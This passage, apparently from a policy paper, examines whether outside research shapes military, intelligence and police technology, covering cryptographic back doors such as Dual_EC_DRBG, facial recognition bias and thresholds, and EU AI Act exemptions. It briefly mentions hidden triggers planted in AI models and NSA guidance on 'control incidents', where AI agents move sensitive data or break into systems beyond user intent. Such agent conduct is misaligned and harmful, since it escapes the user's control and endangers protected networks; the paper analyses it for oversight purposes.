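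A law can still have little effect. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to create a committee on advanced AI, co-chaired by the deputy secretary, by 1 April 2026. By the end of June, no public document showed that the committee existed. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months.

Another part of the 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models. It is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time companies will have replaced today's models several times. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people at the Pentagon use it in a year. That threshold would cover a chatbot for writing memos but not an agent that helps twenty officers plan air strikes, although the agent's failures could do far more harm.

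Enforcement is the largest weakness. If the Pentagon ignored a rule about fail-safes, the people most at risk would usually be foreigners in a war zone, who have little chance of bringing a case in an American court. In practice Congress has to enforce such rules through hearings and budgets, and it may not want to confront the military during a war. A law without testers to check compliance would also share the problem of the tenets. The Senate draft gives the test office a large new task in the same year the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

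A statute can also give civilian researchers a way to influence the Pentagon's AI. The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on a security framework for AI that covers dangers such as poisoned training data. With their input, the Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing the risks, even though the January strategy had already stated the result of that comparison.

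## Intelligence agencies and research done in secret

Congress has required the Pentagon to report which autonomous weapons it fields, but intelligence agencies classify most of what they do with AI. Premise 4 claims in part that outsiders cannot scrutinise what they cannot see, and that claim relies on this secrecy.

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is the best-documented test of whether civilian research can shape work done in secret. Intelligence agencies have long worked on it in secret, academics have studied it openly since the 1970s, and enough of the secret work has become public to compare the two. Cryptography is easier for outsiders to influence than AI, though, because an agency that wants banks and telephone makers to use a code has to give them something outsiders can examine, but it never has to release the AI that sorts its intercepted messages.

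### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a code to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, the NSA advised on it, and in 1977 the bureau adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The user's secret key was 56 bits (binary digits) long. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day.

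Critics also distrusted the code's eight central tables of numbers, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers. The tables might have contained a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

The critics were right about the key but wrong about the tables. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance predicts give clues to the key. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables could make it much weaker.

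Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept this secret because publication would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. The secret researchers were therefore about 16 years ahead of public ones, and they had used what they knew to strengthen a public code.

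The outsiders took even longer to settle the argument about the DES key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. By then NIST had opened a public competition for a replacement. Cryptographers from many countries entered and attacked one another's designs. Two Belgian researchers won, and their code became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Two years later the US government approved it for top-secret information.

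That approval is good evidence that civilians can shape the design of tools that intelligence agencies rely on. It also fits premise 3, because a code that has survived years of public attempts to break it serves the agencies' mission.

Civilians who make a discovery may not know whether an intelligence agency made it first. Between 1970 and 1973, James Ellis and Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out *public-key cryptography*, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics reinvented it in 1976 and 1977, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997, so for twenty years anyone measuring what the agencies had learned from the academics would have got the wrong answer.

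### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher but let the government listen in with legal authority. Two government bodies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip. During a call, the chip would also send a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check.

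Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same system and noticed that that number had only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the card. The chip would then encrypt the call as strongly as ever, but the block would no longer give the government the key.

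Blaze's finding became public in June 1994, 14 months after the announcement. The NSA had been ahead on the code itself, but an outsider found a flaw in the system built around it without seeing any classified documents. Defenders of the chip replied that few callers would wait 42 minutes. That was a reasonable reply for telephone calls, but less so for email, because a user could prepare in advance.

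The government had largely given up on Clipper by 1996. Blaze probably only hastened the chip's failure, because companies and privacy groups already opposed it and few customers wanted a telephone that the government held a key to.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, although it was much slower than the others. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and nobody had explained convincingly where they came from.

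In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why this mattered. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number, *s*. It outputs most of the digits of *sQ* and takes its next secret number from *sP*. If the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by *d* gives *dsQ*, which equals *sP* and so gives them the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator goes on to produce.

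Nobody could realistically calculate *d* from the two points, but someone who chose *d* first could easily produce a matching pair. Shumow and Ferguson had therefore shown that a back door was possible, but they could not prove that anyone had built one, and they said they were not accusing NIST of doing so.

NIST kept the generator in its standard, and the company RSA Security kept it as the default in a popular software library. In September 2013, journalists reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against the generator that month and removed it from the final revised standard in 2015. Outsiders had found the problem in about a year, six years before NIST acted.

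The NSA has never confirmed that it built a back door. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 warning was "regrettable". The weakness may also have helped others. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised changes in its software, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of *Q*.

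AI researchers face a similar problem. They can prove that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, but not that an intelligence agency's model contains one. Blaze had a device he could test, but most AI researchers will not have access to an agency's model. If they find a fault in a commercial model instead, the agency can reply that its own version is different.

### The warnings of December 2026

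In 2026 information went the other way, from AI companies to the government. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

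The government had already acted on the news on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, codes designed to resist future quantum computers. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other government offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and confirmed that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries.

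Companies test what a model can do before releasing it partly for safety reasons, so this looks like a civilian safety practice changing an intelligence agency's plans, though mainly their timing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security purchases already had to use quantum-resistant codes from 1 January 2027, and that an earlier presidential order had moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. The episode is only indirect evidence about the AI that agencies build, because it concerns their encryption.

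Only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses the companies reported, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. If it had, the secret researchers were ahead again, as they were with DES. The companies would still have made a difference, because the NSA issued this warning only after they came forward. Keeping quiet becomes more dangerous once two companies have found a weakness, because a foreign laboratory may find it too.

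The secrecy has already misled people. Otto connected the warning to papers Anthropic had published on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum codes. Three days later, the companies said those papers were unrelated to the weaknesses. They named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Cryptographers had to guess which codes were weak, partly from the ones the NSA had told operators to replace.

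Some of this silence is justified, because criminals could use an attack if the companies published it before banks could replace their encryption. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would. The US government has a process for weighing these interests, which Soghoian thinks favours secrecy.

The NSA may also want more control over the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said the agency was considering a rule that would let it see significant findings first, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. One of them said Anthropic had lost nearly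 two months because of the pause.

On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make these decisions because of its strong interest in encryption. Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer whom the two companies cited, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the discoveries.

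If the reports are right, secrecy can extend further than premise 4 implies. The premise concerns research inside the state, but here an agency would be extending secrecy to research that began in private companies. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A company that tells an agency about a danger may therefore gain influence over the agency's plans but lose the freedom to discuss the danger with anyone else.

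### How the agencies govern their own AI

American intelligence agencies have had public principles for AI since July 2020. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, published six. They commit the agencies to:

- respect the law and act with integrity;
- be transparent and accountable;
- be objective and equitable;
- develop and use AI in a way that is centred on people;
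- make systems secure and resilient;
- draw on science and technology, including research from outside government.

The last principle directly encourages civilian influence. An accompanying framework gives staff questions to ask about a system, such as what could go wrong and who is accountable. But the principles set no thresholds that a system must meet. The public also cannot see which projects have applied them, or tell from an agency's published documents how closely it follows them.

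The NSA also has a centre for AI security, which General Paul Nakasone announced in 2023, when he led the agency. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, it was meant to develop evaluation methods and risk frameworks, and Nakasone planned for it to work with industry and academia. The NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

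In October 2026 the centre, NIST and other bodies published ten practices for handling *control incidents*. The NSA defines these as cases in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system. Civilian alignment researchers had worried about this for years, and the guidance is partly for people who protect military and intelligence networks. Civilian research plausibly influenced the guidance, though an agency would want to stop software from leaking its secrets even if no academic had written about the problem. The guidance is advisory, so its publication does not prove that anyone follows it.

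The main job of the NSA's security centre is to protect AI from foreign spies and saboteurs, and it has no general duty to check whether the NSA uses its own AI well. Its place in the agency may be changing. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency is creating a new centre for AI, and that nobody had yet decided what would happen to the division that houses the security centre. General Joshua Rudd, who now heads the NSA, told senators in January that his "first priority is speed".

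President Trump's national security memo of June 2026 moved more of the rules out of public view. It ordered a classified annex by early September. President Biden's 2024 memo, which it replaced, also had a classified annex, but it came with a public framework that, as EPIC describes it, prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. Trump's memo has no such framework, so outsiders can no longer compare an agency's conduct with a published list.

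The White House also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two White House officials would review the methods before publication, which is required only "where appropriate". Under another clause, rules on AI in national security systems should match those for ordinary federal agencies as far as appropriate, so civilian researchers who improve the ordinary rules may indirectly improve the national security rules.

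Unlike university researchers, in-house testers can use real intercepts and see what analysts ask a model to do. However, they work for the agencies whose systems they test. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Congress should pay for independent evaluation.

Cryptographers design a code to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, so they can publish the design and let others look for mistakes. An intelligence agency could similarly publish its test methods and keep the test questions and results secret. Outsiders could then notice, for example, that a test of translation software never checks whether the software drops the word "not". An enemy would learn something about what the agency tests, but not which sentences its software gets wrong.

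### Inspectors and cleared researchers

Britain relies more on an outside inspector. In 2021 GCHQ promised fairness, transparency and accountability in a paper on the ethics of AI. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers, including when they use AI. The commissioner's inspectors can examine classified records, and a panel of outside scientists and engineers advises on new technology.

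Inspectors with this kind of access can find faults that outsiders cannot. Suppose an AI tool wrongly labels one traveller in 100 as a suspect. An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen cases has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, even without knowing how the tool works. But the inspector must know that the tool exists and be able to tell which labels are wrong.

The British system has failed to meet the first of these conditions. In 2019 the commissioner learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing personal data without the required safeguards, and that people inside MI5 had known this for years. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some of the data unlawfully. Inspectors forced changes only after MI5 told them about the problem.

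Researchers with security clearances can also work for the agencies or advise them. Besides the reserve of outside experts, Trump's memo calls for joint exercises in which the NSA and willing companies attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. A cleared researcher could discover that an agency's model behaves worse on classified documents than on public ones and help fix the problem before it harmed anyone.

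The usual objection to secret research is that the researchers cannot publish, so other scientists cannot check their results and officials can ignore their warnings without embarrassment. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls.

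A later review of the programme suggests a partial answer to the objection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members have clearances, published its findings in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board needed classified evidence to reach its conclusion, but it could publish a report without revealing the details of operations, and so could influence the public debate.

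However, the board did this review only after the leak, and such bodies can lose their independence. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it too few to open new investigations. Cleared researchers would have more influence if a law gave them the right to report to Congress and to publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date. The agency would still need to remove real secrets, but it should not be able to block a summary just because the findings are embarrassing.

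## Police use of facial recognition after outside testing

Police operate more openly than intelligence agencies. The people they arrest can get a lawyer and challenge the evidence, and elected politicians control police budgets. When a researcher finds a fault in police software, outsiders can often see whether the police change anything. Facial recognition is the best-documented example, because several laboratories have measured its errors and police can reduce one kind of error by changing a single setting.

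### How a face match works

Facial recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The user sets a *threshold*, and the software reports a possible match when the score reaches it. In live use, the software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. In a *retrospective* search, an officer submits a picture, such as one from a shop's security camera, and the software lists the most similar faces in a database of people the police have detained.

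Suppose two pictures of the same burglar score 0.58 because he wore sunglasses in one of them, while pictures of two cousins score 0.61. No threshold gets both pairs right, because any threshold low enough to match the burglar's pictures also matches the cousins'. A threshold between the two scores, such as 0.60, gets both pairs wrong.

For live cameras in London and Cardiff, Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured how often each kind of mistake happens. The table applies those rates to an invented crowd of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on a watchlist of 10,000 faces:

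| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | Wanted people missed | Other people wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94 | 6 | about 65 | about 59% |
| 0.60 | 85 | 15 | about 14 | about 86% |
| 0.64 | 79 | 21 | fewer than 4 | at least 95% |

Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the highest spares more than 60 innocent people a false alert but misses 15 more wanted people. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there were only 10, the lowest threshold would still falsely flag about 65 people, and nearly nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

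### Tests of unequal errors

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft published *Gender Shades*, which made bias in face software a public issue. They tested how accurately three companies' products classified people by sex, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product misclassified more than 0.8 percent of light-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 percent of dark-skinned women.

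The study tested how well software guessed a person's sex, not how well it matched two faces, so it did not show how often police would stop the wrong person. A follow-up in 2019 found that Microsoft's error rate for dark-skinned women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 percent and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 percent. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 percent for the same group. Amazon's higher rate suggests that Microsoft and IBM improved partly because the researchers had named them.

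In December 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, published a test of 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs, mostly from police, visa and border records. When comparing one photograph with another, many of the algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for West African, East African and East Asian faces as for Eastern European ones. Some algorithms from China did not produce extra false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training are one cause. A few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups when searching a database, so a police force could reduce the problem by choosing its supplier carefully.

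Mansfield's study at the UK's National Physical Laboratory came about partly because of a court ruling. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won a case against South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras. The Court of Appeal found, among other things, that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. Forces then stopped using live cameras for nearly two years, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. At the end of 2021 the laboratory won a contract to test the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police.

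About 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real operations in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to record every pass. To count false matches, the laboratory later replayed the video and used the software to compare the volunteers' faces with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. It then added the volunteers' own photographs to measure how often the software recognised them.

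At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, 22 of them Black, although Black volunteers made 29 percent of the passes. At 0.60 the differences between ethnic groups were no longer statistically significant, and at 0.64 there were no false matches. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher where possible.

At a threshold of 0.60, with one set of camera settings, the software wrongly matched seven volunteers. None of them was white, although white volunteers made 45 percent of the passes. The difference was not significant, but seven people are too few to show whether the bias had gone or had only become too rare to measure. False matches were still rare, which matters a lot to people walking past. With a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield expected about one false alert for every 6,000 of them.

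### The threshold on London's streets

The Metropolitan Police cites this study for its live cameras. The force uses a threshold of at least 0.60 and has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its officers must give a full rationale for using a lower threshold.

The 0.60 threshold is poor evidence of influence, because it was already the manufacturer's default. The increase to 0.64 is better evidence, because it meant recognising about 6 fewer wanted people in every 100, which a police force is unlikely to accept without a reason. In return, the force could tell courts and the public that an outside laboratory had found its settings fair. But police can still lower the threshold without asking a judge.

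In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the volunteers' images to evaluate live facial recognition software from another supplier, Corsight. Essex Police paused its live cameras after a study found possible bias, worked on the software with the supplier, and commissioned a further academic assessment. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes the force as "now confident" that it can start again. Outside research changed the force's procedures and delayed its use of the cameras, but did not end it. By then 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live cameras, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament.

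### The threshold for the national database

Outside testing had much less effect on searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, puts the number of face searches at around 25,000 a month in its *Summary* (2025) of a test that it had commissioned from the same laboratory. The software is from Cognitec, a different company, so its thresholds are not comparable with those of the live cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often a search found the right person, and how often it returned a wrong one when the right person was not in the database:

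| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

False matches were most common in searches for Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, a thousand searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a false match about 99 times, compared with about once for white women. The person falsely matched is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person searched for, and may become a suspect in a crime they did not commit.

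Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, about 3,500 would produce a possible match instead of about 14,000.

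The forces valued the leads they lost, but the documents do not show how many of those leads were useful. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct matches in 100. The loss in practice may have been larger because security cameras take worse pictures than those used in the laboratory, and blur lowers the score of a correct match. Many of the missing leads may also have pointed to the wrong people. The council could have checked how many of a few hundred lost matches led to the right person, but nobody has published such a check.

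The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use now. The Home Office's summary says that searches at the operational setting find the right person more than 99 percent of the time. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and those are the thresholds with large differences between groups. In the year to March 2026, 74 percent of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). So the police have probably not returned to the higher threshold.

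The decision was easier to reverse because few people knew about it. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the public did not hear until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had also only just found out. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

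The Home Office has responded by buying a new algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. In December 2025 it planned to test the algorithm in operation in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises it to forces from 2027, more than two years after the police chiefs learned of the fault. This fits premise 3, that states take up the safety findings that serve the mission, because the police rejected a remedy that gave them fewer leads and the government then bought one that may not reduce them.

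Until then, the Home Office relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check every match. In 2026, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that in a few cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The same inspectorate had urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

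### Companies that stopped selling

The killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States, and three technology companies changed their facial recognition policies within a few days in June. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law to regulate it.

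The research had helped make this possible. All three companies' error rates had been published, and Amazon had publicly disputed the findings on Rekognition. But the research alone was not enough, since Amazon kept selling to police for more than a year after the follow-up study and stopped only after the protests began.

The three companies gave up little business. Microsoft said that it had not sold facial recognition to US police, and most forces bought from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling to them. So did Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites without permission. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service by early 2020, but Clearview did not submit its software to NIST for testing until 2021. Police who lost access to Rekognition could therefore switch to a supplier whose software had undergone less outside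 testing, an example of displacement.

The main restraint on Clearview came from a state law. Illinois forbids companies to collect people's face data without consent, and civil liberties groups sued Clearview under this law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies nationwide, and not to sell it to any police in Illinois for five years. IBM's restraint proved narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 the company won a contract to build a biometrics system for the Home Office that would include face matching.

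### City bans and their repeal

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019. Over the next two years, more than a dozen American cities did the same, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Council members often cited the bias studies. This is the strongest kind of influence because the bans addressed whether police should use the technology at all, not just how they should configure it.

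Some of the bans were short-lived. New Orleans passed one in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022, when murders were rising and the police wanted help solving them. In 2021, Virginia's legislature stopped local police from using the technology without its approval, then allowed it again the next year.

Virginia's new law kept part of what the researchers had achieved. It requires police to use software that NIST has tested, that finds the right person at least 98 percent of the time, and that performs about equally well across demographic groups. Few findings about AI have become a legal requirement so directly. But the 98 percent requirement limits missed matches, not the false matches that get innocent people arrested. The British database software would meet that requirement at a threshold of 0.80, even though its false match rates at that setting differed greatly between demographic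 groups.

Police also found ways round the bans. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run searches for them. The next year it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only limited searches for suspects in violent crimes. Journalists discovered both practices, which were breaches only because of the bans, and New Orleans suspended the alerts.

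### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 police near Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image from a shop's security camera. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. Most of those arrested were not white, but one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail.

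Nine is a minimum, because American police often do not disclose face matches, and defendants cannot complain about a match they don't know about. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, but some may have gone unreported because police do not always record when they use the software.

Detroit settled with Williams in 2024. Under the settlement, its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. The second rule matters because the software looks for people who resemble the culprit. If it picks an innocent lookalike, a witness is likely to pick the same person from the line-up for the same reason, and the two mistakes will look like independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

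Most defendants get less help. Researchers at Georgetown University found that courts have not applied to facial recognition the limits they place on other forensic methods, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *The faults of forensic facial recognition*.

### Why some changes lasted

The changes lasted where someone outside the police could notice a reversal and act on it. If Detroit's police go back to arresting people on a match alone, Williams's lawyers can return to court. The Metropolitan Police publishes its live threshold every year alongside the study that supports it, so lowering it would be embarrassing. Nobody outside the government could object when the database threshold went back down. In November 2026 the Home Office proposed a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also wants to make independent testing for bias compulsory, but both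 measures still need legislation.

How much police lost by raising the match threshold also mattered. London's police lost a small share of their matches with the higher threshold for live facial recognition, while forces lost three-quarters of their leads with the higher threshold for database searches. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems do different jobs, but it suggests that researchers who can reduce what police lose by fixing a fault will do more good than those who only measure the fault again.

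Published tests are the part of this record most applicable to more secretive bodies. Armies and intelligence agencies buy face recognition software from some of the same companies as the police, and anyone can read NIST's results before choosing a product. An agency could therefore end up with a fairer product without telling the researchers whose work made that possible.

Intelligence agencies are harder to sue than police because people often cannot prove they were watched. Bridges could sue over facial recognition because he had seen the police van. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Local bans on facial recognition also do not bind national agencies. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that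 US immigration officers were scanning people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

Corsight's facial recognition software has been used under very different conditions in Britain and Gaza. A public laboratory in Britain tested it on consenting volunteers. Israeli military intelligence used the company's technology to look for members of Hamas in Gaza, the *New York Times* reported in 2024, and officers told the newspaper that it had wrongly flagged some civilians. The Israeli military has not published a match threshold or an error rate, and Palestinians detained by soldiers at a checkpoint have little chance of finding out whether a face match was the reason.

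## Legal exemptions, international talks and China

Ed Bridges could challenge the cameras in Cardiff because privacy and equality law covered the police who ran them. Premise 4 depends partly on the claim that legislators exempt armies and intelligence agencies from laws that would let outsiders bring similar challenges. European law is a good test of this claim because the European Union has the broadest AI law of any major power, and its drafters had to specify what the law doesn't cover.

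### What European law leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their products, keep records and let people intervene. It does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU privacy law still applied to telephone companies when a government ordered them to keep customers' data for national security. The AI Act's wording on entities makes a similar ruling on AI much less likely.

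One reason for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU could not have regulated intelligence agencies' AI. A national parliament could still pass a law covering its own army's AI.

Some civilian researchers had tried to put military AI on the agenda. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines, and one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger later recounted that members from industry objected to the phrase, and the guidelines published in April 2019 used "critical concerns" instead. Five years later the AI Act banned social scoring but did not cover autonomous weapons. The same experts had raised both subjects together, so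 this is fairly good evidence for premise 4.

Police get less freedom under the Act, which bans them from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Other rules are looser for police than for everyone else. Two people must normally confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but a country can drop this check for its police if its law treats it as disproportionate. Police also register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

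The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. It is slightly stricter on intelligence agencies. A country is not "required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The treaty gives no outsider the power to check whether they do.

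Armies that are exempt from AI laws must still obey older laws. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. Civilian researchers could improve these legal reviews by giving lawyers better ways to test how an AI system behaves. But few states publish their reviews, so the researchers would usually not find out whether their work had helped.

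### One product, two customers

The word "exclusively" leaves a gap in the exemption, because armies buy a lot of software that civilians also use. Suppose a company in Rotterdam sells a program that ranks injured people by how urgently they need treatment. The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. Assume that the duties for such systems, which the EU has been phasing in, are fully in force. The company sells the program to a hospital and to an army's medical corps:

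| | Does the Act cover the product? | Does the Act cover how the customer uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital buys the ordinary version | Yes | Yes |
| The army buys the ordinary version | Yes | No |
| The army buys a version made only for armies | No | No |
| The army lends that version to a hospital after an earthquake | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the army gets a program that the company has tested and that a doctor can overrule, because the company had to build it that way for the hospital. But only the hospital has to watch for faults, report serious ones and train staff to supervise the program. If the program underrates burns on dark skin, the hospital must tell the company and the authorities, while an army medic who notices the same fault does not have to tell anyone outside the army.

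Suppose the army wants the program to prioritize soldiers who can return to fighting soonest. The company builds a version that does this and sells it only to armies. This version probably keeps most of the original engineering, but the Act no longer requires any tests of it. If the army later lends it to a civilian hospital, whoever uses it there must make it comply with the Act.

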